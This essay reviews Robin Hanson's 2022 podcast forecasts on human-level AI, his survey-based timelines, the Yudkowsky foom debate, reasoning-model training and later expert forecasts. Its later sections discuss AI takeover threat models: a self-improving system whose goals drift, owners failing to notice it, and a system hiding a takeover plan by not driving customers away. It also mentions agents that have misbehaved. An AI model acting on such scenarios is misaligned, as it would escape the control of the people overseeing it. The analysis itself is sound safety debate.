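# Robin Hanson's AI forecasts on the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2022, and how they have held up

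## The episode and what Hanson said about AI in it

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who writes about prediction markets, hidden motives and the distant future. On 9 June 2022 the AI researcher Lex Fridman released an interview with him on the Lex Fridman Podcast. About 18 minutes of it are about artificial intelligence. Hanson said that human-level AI was a long way off, that progress toward it would be mostly gradual, and that impressive AI demonstrations had often made little money. Human-level AI here means AI that can do the full range of mental work people do; he gave no stricter test in the segment. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than six months later, on 30 November 2022, so his remarks show what an informed doubter expected shortly before the boom.

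Hanson came to economics late. He earned master's degrees in physics and philosophy at the University of Chicago, then spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to the biography in *Existential Hope with Robin Hanson*. He returned to graduate school at 34 and later earned a doctorate in social science at Caltech. His hands-on work in AI therefore dates from the 1980s and early 1990s, well before large neural networks dominated the field.

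As an economist, he helped pioneer prediction markets, in which people trade assets that pay out according to the answer to a question, so that the price serves as a forecast. On the podcast, he suggested that research laboratories could fund themselves by trading on what they learn, for instance in a market on the mass of the electron neutrino. Other markets could rate living scholars by letting people bet on what historians will think of them in several centuries. *Robin Hanson on Grabby Aliens, Emulated Humans, Great Filters, and the Elephant*, a forum post about the episode, also credits him with the "Great Filter", the idea that the sky looks empty because some step on the way to advanced life is extremely unlikely.

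Hanson had been arguing about AI in public for well over a decade before the episode. In 2008 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk with whom he shared a blog, over whether a single AI system could improve itself so fast that it would soon overpower everyone else. Yudkowsky thought this was a serious danger, while Hanson thought it very unlikely. The argument continued long after 2008. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania describes trying to book both men to discuss it and getting only Hanson. When the forecasting research group AI Impacts asked Hanson in 2019 about reducing AI risk, his first reaction was that it was probably the wrong time to be putting effort into it, according to *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

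His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a different route to thinking machines, brain emulation. An "em" is a computer simulation of a particular scanned human brain that behaves as that person would. Hanson works out what an economy of ems would look like if it stayed competitive.

### Eighteen minutes out of four hours

The episode lasts 4 hours, 18 minutes and 35 seconds in the podcast feed, according to the listing for the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Robin Hanson* (2022), and AI takes up about 7% of that. The times below are from the video version. According to the podcast's show notes, each part starts about five minutes later in the audio feed because the introduction is longer.

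| Part of the conversation | Starts at | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Grabby aliens | 0:01:52 | 38 minutes |
| War, global government, humanity's future | 0:39:36 | 28 minutes |
| Aliens who might visit Earth, UFO sightings | 1:08:02 | 52 minutes |
| Conspiracy theories, hidden motives, medicine | 1:59:43 | 34 minutes |
| Institutions | 2:34:01 | 27 minutes |
| Physics | 3:00:54 | 5 minutes |
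| Artificial intelligence | 3:05:46 | 18 minutes |
| Economics, political science | 3:23:35 | 9 minutes |
| Advice, personal questions, immortality, simulation, meaning of life | 3:32:45 | 40 minutes |

The episode spent about five times as long on aliens as on AI. Fridman raised AI while going through the fields Hanson had studied and asking for a "view quake" from each, Hanson's term for an insight that dramatically changes how one sees the world. Hanson made his predictions as the two men argued over his answer.

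Large language models, the kind of neural network that ChatGPT would later run on, already existed that month. They learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, with 175 billion adjustable parameters, in 2020, and Google had announced PaLM, with 540 billion, in April 2022. But GPT-3 was mainly a tool for developers, who paid to connect their own software to it, and PaLM was still a research system inside Google. Few people had used a chatbot built on such a model, and revenue from the models was small.

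Neither man named a language model in the AI segment. Fridman talked about robots, self-driving cars and neural networks in general. Some people were already asking whether this wave of AI differed from earlier ones, and Hanson faced that question later in the year on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, in the episode *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. His press list, George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, dates that conversation to 24 November 2022, six days before ChatGPT came out.

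### The claims, in the order he made them

The times in brackets refer to the video version.

1. The human mind is far more complicated than newcomers to AI think (3:06). People arrive from other fields, hit on one concept, and believe that building it will give them human-level AI.
2. Human-level AI is at least a decade away and, with less confidence, at least three decades away (3:09).
3. AI covers all mental tasks, which may be something like half of everything, so it must consist of many parts (3:13). Any one innovation will then have only a small effect on the whole.
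4. Ems would arrive as a big jump, because a brain emulation that is only 25% right is useless, while one that passes some threshold can replace a worker (3:17). If the first ems cost a billion dollars each, however, their use would still spread gradually as the price fell.
5. Progress towards human-level AI will be about as "chunky" as past progress in computing (3:20). Chunkiness is Hanson's word for how far a field advances in a few big jumps rather than many small steps, and he called AI "modestly chunky": some surprising innovation with a big effect turns up every ten years or so.
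6. Impressive AI demonstrations have often failed to become commercial value (3:23). Hanson put this as a point about the history of the field, after Fridman had argued that there was now far more money to be made from AI.

Fridman resisted much of this. He said he had long ago got over the shock of how hard AI was, and was now surprised by how much a large neural network could do with a simple method. He also expected human-level AI to come in bigger jumps than Hanson did.

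### Who gave the two dates

Only the second claim includes numbers, and it is not certain who made it. The machine transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Robin Hanson* episode has no speaker labels and garbles words throughout. For example, it renders "em" as "M" and seventy years of computer science as seven. It also runs several remarks together in the passage containing this claim. Someone says that human-level AI might be hundreds of years away or a couple of years away, and that he cannot tell which. A garbled phrase about confidence and "at least a decade" follows, then another about "at least three decades", and then an offer to argue the case in either direction.

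This makes much more sense as an exchange than as one man's speech, since someone who cannot choose between two years and several hundred would have no good reason to be confident of ten. On that reading, Fridman declines to guess, Hanson gives his two figures, and Fridman replies that he could defend either side.

The best evidence for this reading comes about a minute later, when Fridman says "So you said at least 10 years", attributing the first estimate to Hanson. The second estimate directly follows the first and begins with "And", so it is very probably Hanson's too. A second machine transcript of the episode marks many changes of speaker with a dash. It lacks the line about a decade but has the next line in clearer form: "And mildly confident it's at least three decades." No dash precedes that line, which is consistent with the same speaker continuing.

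Hanson also gives the longer figure in The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans*, where he is "pretty sure" that human-level AI will not come within thirty years and offers to bet on it. He is more confident there than "mildly" suggests.

Both dates are therefore almost certainly Hanson's, but neither transcript names its speakers, so only the audio can fully confirm who gave them and in what exact words. He seems to have been surer of one decade than of three, but this reading depends on his being "pretty" confident of the first and "mildly" confident of the second, and no single transcript has both words intact. Both figures are lower bounds. "At least a decade" rules out human-level AI before June 2032 but is consistent with its arrival in either 2035 or 2135.

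### Grabby aliens and artificial descendants

The episode opened with grabby aliens, a subject that also bears on AI. These are civilisations that expand fast through space and visibly change what they occupy. Hanson and his coauthors built a mathematical model of where and when such civilisations appear. Its three parameters are a power, a rate constant and an expansion speed.

Hanson estimates the power from the history of life on Earth. In his account, advanced life has to get through a series of "hard steps", such as photosynthesis, complex cells and multicellular bodies, which would take trillions of years on average on a random planet. The chance of getting through *n* of them by time *t* grows as *t* to the power *n*. On the few planets that succeed, the steps are roughly evenly spaced, with a gap of similar length between the last step and the time the planet becomes uninhabitable.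 The number of steps can therefore be estimated from a single gap. If the habitable window lasts *T* years and a gap lasts *d* years, there are about *T*/*d* − 1 steps. Earth has about 1.1 billion years left for complex life, and life took about 0.4 billion years to appear. With a window of 5.4 billion years, these gaps give 3.9 and 12.5 steps. Hanson settles on about six, and allows anything from three to twelve.

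Hanson estimates the rate constant, which sets how often civilisations arise overall, from today's date, assuming that humanity is a typical newcomer. To estimate the expansion speed, he notes that civilisations spreading at 1% of the speed of light would appear to us as altered spheres larger than the full moon. Nobody sees any, so he infers that they expand at more than a third of the speed of light and have almost reached an observer by the time they become visible.

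Hanson's main argument for the model is that humanity looks far too early. The average star will last about five trillion years, roughly a thousand times as long as Earth can support life. If the chance of advanced life rises with the sixth power of the time available, it is 10¹⁸ times higher over that longer period. Almost every civilisation would then arise trillions of years from now if the universe stayed empty, so Hanson concludes that it is not staying empty. He estimates that grabby civilisations have already filled about half of it, and newcomers like us can only appear before they take the rest. By his estimate, grabby civilisations arise about once per million galaxies, and our descendants would meet others in about a billion years if they expanded.

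Hanson told Fridman that those descendants would "almost entirely be artificial", as would any aliens we met, who would long since have given up reproducing biologically. By artificial he meant manufactured, so the prediction covers more than computers and software. He said living cells are tiny factories that lack the economies of scale of large ones, so he expects designed bodies from real factories to win out, even if some of them are still soft and made of hydrocarbons.

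He set no date for it. In the model, humanity has up to 10 million years to start expanding, though Hanson said it might take only a thousand. Expecting artificial descendants on that timescale is consistent with thinking human-level AI is more than thirty years off, as he apparently did.

Hanson presented this as a forecast, separate from the question of whether it would be good. Early in the episode he said he first tries to work out what is likely to happen, and only then asks what people might prefer. He went further in a later interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*, arguing that people should think of AI as their descendants rather than as humanity's greatest threat.

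## How far away human-level AI was

Hanson's doubts about AI grew out of his own failed forecast. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about new AI demonstrations, concluded that machines would soon think better than people, and left for Silicon Valley to work on them. "Needless to say, I was quite wrong," he wrote in The Blaze. He said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that the programs that had impressed him included Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which devised its own rules of thumb. He says similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950.

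Hanson said people made the mistake because they cannot see most of what their own minds do. On the podcast, he said researchers discover this hidden work only by finding out what it takes to solve many particular problems. He had given examples in a 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, saying that people in the 1960s assumed a machine able to play good chess could do anything. An outsider who saw AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, might have assumed the same, he said, whereas an experienced researcher could list the simplifications that made Go easier than most real problems. He doubted that anyone could yet solve all the small, messy problems that an insect solves.

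This explains past overconfidence well, but it includes no estimate of the distance left. It also does not account for neural networks, which can learn skills from examples without anyone listing them first, whereas someone programming each hidden skill by hand faces a very long list. Language models have since borne out Fridman's view that simple methods can go far, because their makers did not write separate programs for translation, summarising and arithmetic.

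### Asking researchers how far they had come

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson (2012) used a separate method, asking people who had worked in one area of AI for at least twenty years how much of the way to human-level ability their area had come in that time. His own answer, for the probability methods he knew best, was 5 to 10%, and he saw no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues at a conference roughly agreed.

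If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps up that pace, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years, which is 400 years at 5% and 200 at 10%. Twenty of those years have already passed, leaving 380 or 180, so a forecast made in 2012 would put human-level AI between 2192 and 2392. Hanson stated his conclusion more loosely, as at least a century and maybe a great many centuries.

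He kept adding answers until 2017. The table gives some of them, with the years left at a constant pace.

| Researcher | Area | Year asked | Covered in 20 years | Years left | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 380 | None |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 180 | None |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 80 | Not given |
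| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | 2013 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Not given |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Faster |
| Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 2015 | 10% | 180 | Slower |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% | 180 | Faster in the last five years |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 | Not given |

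A few researchers reported more progress. Boi Faltings and Kautz both said that programs for constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that obey a set of rules, had reached human level twenty years earlier. Hanson asked people to judge each area as researchers had conceived it two decades before, because anyone looking back can define an area as whatever succeeded.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same arithmetic to about 15 of these answers and got a median of 372 years from 2020, or 2392. For AI Impacts' own 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, it got 36 years, or 2056. Hanson suggested that the gap arose because he had asked only veterans, which explains part of it. Among the eight people in the 2016 survey with at least twenty years in their area, the median was 142 years, while the answers of the 69 with less than ten years' experience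 implied 24.

Veterans may be harder to impress. But if most of the progress was recent, newcomers had worked only in the fast period, and averaging over twenty years would hide the speed-up. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said progress was accelerating. Hanson's own survey contains four reports of acceleration, all from May 2014 or later, when deep learning was spreading through the field. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had already noticed that researchers asked directly for a date put human-level AI only thirty or forty years away, which is hard to reconcile with progress of 5 or 10% in twenty years.

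The weak point is the assumption of a constant pace. Even Cardie's answer, the most optimistic in the table, implied that language processing would not reach human level until about 2093, and Kautz's implied 2196. Language processing advanced far faster than that with the large language models of the 2020s.

### How a century fits with a decade

When AI Impacts asked Hanson in September 2019 whether the 2012 estimate was still roughly his timeline, he defended it. AI Impacts's summary of the interview gives his view as "at least a century, perhaps multiple centuries". Less than three years later, he gave Fridman two much lower figures, at least a decade and at least three decades.

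The figures are compatible because those two were only lower bounds. In The Blaze, he gave a much later best guess, a median of roughly 2150 with wide uncertainty.

How confident Hanson should have been depends on whether progress comes from one breakthrough or many small steps, as he explained in 2019. Suppose the average wait is 200 years. If human-level AI requires a single breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, the chance of it arriving is half a percent next year, about 5% within ten years and 14% within thirty. If it requires many small steps, the wait will be close to the average. Hanson's example was within 10% either way, which makes arrival within thirty years almost impossible. He thought the truth was closer to steady progress. Someone who fully assumed steady progress would have been nearly certain in 2022 that human-level AI was at least ten years away, and even at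 least thirty, so Hanson's apparent "mildly confident" about three decades suggests that he was allowing for some surprise.

Hanson also replied to researchers who said human-level AI was fifty years away. Survey respondents gave dates roughly twice as far off when asked when most people would lose their jobs as when asked when computers could do nearly everything. He thought the two dates should roughly coincide, since employers will use computers once they are cheaper than workers. He took the mismatch as a sign that people answer abstract, distant questions with too much confidence and neglect messy details. That is a fair reason to distrust the fifty-year estimates, though it does not show that the true date is later.

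### The inner-monologue test

In April 2022, two months before the episode, Hanson described on his blog what it would take for an AI to impress him, using Google's new language model PaLM as his example. PaLM had been trained on 780 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). He granted that it did well on many small language tasks, but compared this to schools that teach to the test. He argued that what matters in human talk is thinking together, and wrote that PaLM still basically "babbles". He doubted that more parameters and data would fix this.

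He suggested an inner monologue instead. The system would talk to itself indefinitely and keep updating its internal representations from what it had said, in a way that made it better at other useful tasks. He admitted that he did not know how to arrange this. He wrote that he would "sit up and take notice" when the main improvements in broadly capable language systems came from such monologues, or from thinking together on useful tasks. If that worked across a wide range of topics, it would look to him more like artificial general intelligence, and he did not expect to see that "for a long time".

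One reader objected that experts have a terrible record of predicting which methods will matter, so Hanson would do better to name a capability. Hanson answered that he had not said the method he named was the only thing that would excite him. Another reader wrote that getting PaLM to talk to itself would be easy, but training it this way required an objective or a win condition.

Researchers had already started on both parts of the problem. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They showed a model a few worked examples with the intermediate steps written out, and it then wrote out its own steps and got more answers right. Google used this technique, which doesn't change the model, in testing PaLM. Eric Zelikman and colleagues took the next step in *STaR*, in March 2022. They had a model write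 out its reasoning on questions with known answers, which served as the win condition. They then trained the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeated the process.

OpenAI turned the idea into a product with o1, which it released in preview on 12 September 2024, but it published little about the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1*, in January 2025. The simplest version, R1-Zero, works like this:

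1. Engineers start with a large language model that has learned only to predict text.
2. They give it a problem with a checkable answer and tell it to write out its reasoning first.
3. The model makes a group of separate attempts at the same problem.
4. A simple program scores each attempt. It compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs computer code against tests. It also checks the format, but nobody grades the reasoning itself.
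5. The training algorithm compares each score with the group's average. It then adjusts the model so that the words in better attempts become more likely and the words in worse ones less likely.
6. The engineers repeat this over thousands of rounds.

In step 5, the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation. A right answer might score 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of 16 attempts are then right, each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If 12 are right, each right attempt gets only about +0.6. A success on a hard problem therefore changes the model more than a success on an easy one.

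DeepSeek measured the effect on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. R1-Zero solved 15.6% of the problems on a single attempt before this training and 71.0% after it. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. During training, the model's reasoning also grew longer, and it began to check its own steps, although nobody had given it examples of doing so. For the finished R1, DeepSeek trained the model on some example reasoning at the start and later on about 600,000 selected pieces of reasoning that the system had produced. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME.

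Reasoning models meet most of Hanson's test. They have broad language abilities, and R1-Zero gained 55 points from practice at talking to itself, with no added parameters and no new human text to imitate. Such gains have also been large across the field. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* cites work by the philosopher Toby Ord, who has argued that recent AI gains come mostly from inference scaling, which largely means letting models write more reasoning before they answer.

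Reasoning models fall short of the system Hanson wanted, which would keep talking and keep learning from what it says. A reasoning model learns from its monologues during training, but its parameters normally stay fixed after release. What it works out in one conversation is gone in the next unless someone saves it as notes. The training also works best where a program can check the answer, so it suits mathematics and programming better than tasks where people disagree about what a good answer is.

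Hanson's timing looks worse than his choice of test. OpenAI released its o1 model 29 months after his post. He never said how long "a long time" was, and the phrase may refer only to monologue that works across a wide range of topics, but 29 months is short for someone thinking in centuries. His doubt about parameters and data was half right. Scale alone did not produce the jump, but DeepSeek started from a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 19 times as many as PaLM.

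### The two floors in December 2026

The ten-year floor runs until June 2032 and the thirty-year floor until June 2052. Neither can be confirmed before its date, but the arrival of human-level AI before then would prove it wrong. Four and a half years in, both still hold, since even the forecasters with the shortest timelines put human-level AI in the future.

The distance has shrunk quickly, however. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) introduced a test of the same name, with expert-level questions across many disciplines. The best score then was 8%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The exam covers only a narrow slice of mental work, and Hanson had warned against reading too much into small tests.

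That warning applies less well to original research. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A mathematician disputes the credit for the method. The agents' joint work also comes close to Hanson's other condition, thinking together on a useful task, although he meant a machine that could think with a person.

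Forecasters disagree about what follows. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow it down. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), its forecasters gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That would break Hanson's ten-year floor more than four years early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports similar shifts elsewhere: the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a possible AI takeover within a year. Many sceptics remain. The shortening of expert timelines during 2026 is also the subject of 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

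The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, said 2047. Both dates are consistent with the ten-year floor but fall just short of the thirty-year one. They would be somewhat later without the assumption about this century, but outperforming 90th-percentile professionals is a high bar for "human level".

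The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also gives a reason to lean towards earlier dates. He scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. A good record over 18 months does not guarantee one over decades. Still, the thirty-year floor now looks more likely to fail than to hold, and the ten-year floor is in serious doubt. Hanson's median of 2150 is a century later than the dates from the slower of these panels.

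### Hanson's later timelines

In his November 2022 interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Hanson still proposed his old method of dividing the distance machines had left to go by the distance they had covered in the past twenty years. If the answer was five, human level would be a century away. He did not commit to five, and said that his past attempts had given several centuries. In the terms of his 2012 survey, covering 10% of the distance in twenty years gives a ratio of nine, and covering 5% gives nineteen. He described the result as a projection of existing trends, which brain emulation, the collapse of civilisation or an unusually large innovation could upset. He put the chance of fast AI progress above one in a thousand, but was not sure how far above. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a restatement of his position in which he expected an economic transition "sometime in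 the next few centuries", after which the world economy might double every few months.

Hanson then began to include falling birth rates in his forecasts. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, whose arithmetic implies it was written in about 2023, he argued that innovation keeps pace with the size of the world economy. He reasoned that if population peaks in about thirty years and then shrinks, innovation will nearly stop, perhaps for many centuries. He wanted to know how much innovation remained before then.

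To find out, he compared two economies that start at the same size, one doubling every *D* years and the other halving every *H* years. The shrinking economy's total future output is finite, and the growing one produces the same amount in *T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*) years. With a doubling time of 23.9 years and a halving time of 60, *T* is about 43. Adding the thirty years before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar rate. Halving times of 30 and 120 years give totals of 58 and 92 years.

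The "60-90 years" listed beside human-level AI in the list of topics for Hanson's interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, comes from this argument. In the blog post, it is a deadline for reaching human-level AI rather than a predicted arrival date, and Hanson thought meeting it would be "quite a challenge". If AI missed the deadline, human-level AI would have to wait until population and innovation recovered, perhaps many centuries later.

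Hanson is not known to have publicly applied his inner-monologue test to reasoning models. In 2026, after he wrote about proposals to pause AI, readers of his blog asked whether he had changed his mind about human-level AI being decades or centuries away. Someone who appears to be Hanson replied, "I said nothing about timescales here."

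## Gradual progress, sudden jumps and the case against doom

Hanson's belief in gradual progress also explains why AI catastrophe worried him so little. If AI improves in many small steps, people can fix problems as they appear, but they may not get a second chance if one system can leap far ahead of all the others.

### Why a wide field should advance smoothly

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hanson argued that a single innovation matters less in a wider field. One new design can matter a great deal in a narrow field such as lawnmowers, but hardly any single invention has made a large difference to the whole economy (the conversation's examples were the steam engine and the shipping container). Since AI covers all mental tasks, perhaps half of everything, he expected it to advance more like the economy than like lawnmowers.

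Suppose AI consists of ten equal areas, each improving by 10 points a year on average, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 10 points. If the areas are independent, their good and bad years partly cancel out, and the total improves by 100 points a year on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. Relative to the average, the variation is 100% for a single area and 32% for the total, a reduction by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

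Most of that smoothing disappears if the areas move together. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the variation falls by a factor of only about 1.3. Progress in different areas of modern AI has become somewhat more linked. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 scoring of their old debate, notes that an improvement to the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, would also help with speech and images. Hanson allowed for something like this on the podcast, saying that if human-level AI needed only a few key innovations, one of them could have a bigger effect.

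He thought history pointed the other way. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that citations are distributed in much the same way in every academic field, and that the most cited papers get a fairly small share of the total. Records of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 show some jumps, but even the biggest account for only a small part of the total improvement. He accepted that AlphaGo was a jump, but thought it was no larger than others in 70 years of computing. The locomotive records are better evidence than the citations, because citations measure researchers' attention rather than what a machine can do.

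### Why software might keep pace with hardware

Hanson said that algorithms had improved at about the same rate as hardware over the long run. It is not obvious that software should improve so steadily, because a clever idea can arrive at any time. He explained the steady pace by saying that an algorithm has a fixed cost to get it working and a marginal cost for each further task.

In this invented example, method A uses 10 units of computing to set up and 1 per task, while method B uses 1,000 to set up and 0.1 per task.

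| Tasks | Total cost of A | Total cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 1,010 |
| 1,100 | 1,110 | 1,110 |
| 10,000 | 10,010 | 2,000 |

B is the better method only above 1,100 tasks, and researchers with 500 units of computing cannot try it. Bigger computers let them try B, and later a method C that needs even more computing to set up. Hanson supposed that the computing needed for setup varies across methods by many powers of ten, so each increase in computer size lets researchers test a few more methods. Software then improves roughly in step with hardware.

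The history of deep learning fits this well. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, AlexNet, the image-recognition network usually credited with starting the deep learning boom in 2012, mattered mostly because running on graphics chips allowed it to be much larger. The computing power used in training runs then doubled every six months until 2020. Yudkowsky had expected algorithms to matter far more, and had guessed that a human-level mind could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one from 1996.

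### Fridman's objection

Fridman replied that neural networks had surprised people and that a few breakthroughs might be enough. He thought the supposed revolutions of the 1970s, 80s and 90s looked less revolutionary than the current one, and that AI was too young a field for anyone to conclude much from its past. Hanson answered that 70 years was long enough to see trends. He said that something surprising came along every ten years or so, and that some developments had always looked like the start of a revolution.

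Since then, big advances have come somewhat faster than that. AlexNet appeared in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and the first reasoning models in 2024. Those gaps are five and seven years, though they depend on which advances are counted.

Measured ability has nevertheless risen fairly smoothly. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a software task by the time a human expert needs to do it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), it found that the length of task AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it grows more than threefold in a year and about 380-fold in five. Such growth is gradual in Hanson's sense but extremely fast. He drew the same distinction in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), writing that even when progress was unusually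 rapid, single innovations had rarely changed everything at once.

### What foom would require

Hanson and Fridman do not discuss human extinction in the AI segment of the podcast. Hanson had set out his view in *Foom Update*, a blog post of 6 May 2022, and returned to the subject in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* on 23 June.

Foom is the scenario Hanson had debated with Yudkowsky. In it, a single AI system starts out weak and under its owners' control, then redesigns itself within days or weeks until it outperforms all people and all other computers combined. Its values change unpredictably along the way, which Hanson calls value drift, and by the end nobody can stop it.

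Hanson's basic objection to foom was that nothing like it has happened before. He told Hanania in 2023 that any corporation is already a superintelligence of sorts, since it can do far more than one person and can improve itself, yet corporations don't take over the world. He argued that people already look for the best improvements everywhere, including ways of using code to improve code, and that this search produces the growth we see. In his view, anyone who predicts foom has to explain where a vastly faster method would come from.

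In *AI risk, again*, from March 2023, and in the Quillette essay a month later, Hanson listed what else would have to be true. Together the conditions are roughly these:

1. The system finds a way of improving itself that is far faster than any earlier one.
2. The method works on a very wide range of tasks and keeps working through enormous gains.
3. Competitors do not get hold of it in the meantime.
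4. The system is an agent with its own plans, rather than a tool.
5. Its goals change radically as it grows.
6. Its owners, who test and monitor it, fail to notice in time.

He put the chance of all this at "much less than one percent", according to the extracts in *Linkpost what are reasonable AI fears by Robin Hanson 2023*, a forum discussion of the essay. One critic there replied that the goals need not change, because a system could have bad goals before it became powerful, and that companies were already building agents.

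Those objections can change the estimate substantially. If, for illustration, each of the six conditions has a one-in-three chance and they are independent, the chance of all six is 1 in 729, or 0.14%. Without conditions 4 and 5, it is 1 in 81, or 1.2%. It is higher still if the remaining conditions tend to occur together, as the first two probably would. Foom may still be unlikely, but the estimate of "much less than one percent" depends heavily on which conditions are included and whether they are treated as independent.

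### Waiting for concrete designs

Without foom, Hanson saw little reason to work on controlling AI long in advance. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he imagined a taxi firm whose scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, and said the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI running a whole company or army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies, but owners and governments already face that danger from human managers and generals, and competing firms and armies would limit the harm. He proposed liability insurance for cases where a runaway system might hurt bystanders.

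He also thought early work would be a poor use of resources. He asked AI Impacts to imagine people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war or social media addiction. In his view, they would know too little about either to achieve anything, and would do better to save their resources for people who knew more.

This argument depends heavily on his long timeline. The comparison with the year 1000 holds if advanced AI is centuries away and its design is unknown, but not if dangerous future systems will closely resemble today's. Companies now run AI agents on real tasks, and some of those agents have misbehaved in ways researchers can examine in detail, so by Hanson's own standard it is time to study how to control AI.

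### Descendants who want different things

Hanson never promised that the future would share our values. He told Fridman that people in ancient cultures thought very differently from us, that historical fiction hides this, and that future technology will bring much stronger means of change.

He predicted that our distant descendants would care about the long run. He said that people today care roughly half as much about consequences with each generation that passes, because a child carries only half of a parent's genes. Over a 30-year generation, that is a discount of about 2.3% a year. He expected evolution eventually to favour creatures without this bias. He also predicted that our descendants would consciously want to have more descendants. People now have a jumble of desires, such as the desire for sex, that used to produce many children but no longer do so reliably.

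In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, written in spring 2023, he turned this into a reply to people worried about AI. He argued that cultures change about as fast as technology and the economy, which he expected to change more than fifty times faster within a century or so. Our descendants would then be "unaligned" with us even if they were human, and might live alongside us with more power than we have. He admitted that they might not let older minds retire in peace.

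Hanson says foom differs from ordinary cultural change over generations mainly in its speed, in what the descendants are made of, and in having a single AI in charge, which would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. One reader objected that he had not clearly listed the death of all humans as a difference. Hanson gives a reason to doubt that stopping AI would preserve our values, but the objection is a good one because extinction is much worse than cultural change.

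### The attack on his method

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to his March 2023 post, questions whether economic history has any bearing on AI risk. It argues that to find out whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York could kill everyone on Earth, people would work out the bomb's effects rather than look up how long economic transitions usually last. The reply also denies that our success in managing large organisations is much of a guide to managing something far more intelligent, which could build its own productive economy.

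A commenter who appears to be Hanson replied that a system becomes superintelligent only after foom, so its superintelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. He also complained that the critic rejected his estimates from past trends without offering another basis for estimating.

Another commenter suggested ordinary reasons why the owners might fail. They have no good measure of dangerous abilities and no automatic cut-off during training, and managers who saw a warning might carry on anyway. A commenter who appears to be Hanson replied that businesses track revenue closely and would investigate if customers left. This is a weak answer because, as the other commenter pointed out, a system planning a takeover would be unlikely to drive customers away first. On the main point, each side exposed a gap in the other's case, since a trend cannot rule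 out a new mechanism and the critics had not shown how likely theirs was.

### His three observations, four years on

*Foom Update* made three observations about the AI systems of May 2022. Hanson called them only weak evidence because he thought much more advanced AI was still a long way off.

Hanson said that the systems' values were simple and quite separate from everything else in them. That was reasonable for models that had mostly learned to predict text, but it is now out of date. Companies have since trained their models to behave in particular ways, and this training alters the same parameters that hold the models' knowledge. Still, companies make these changes deliberately during training, unlike the sudden drift that foom involves. In the forum discussion of the Quillette essay, commenters disagreed over how well such training works. One thought that people had roughly chosen GPT-4's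 values, while another thought current technology could not do even that.

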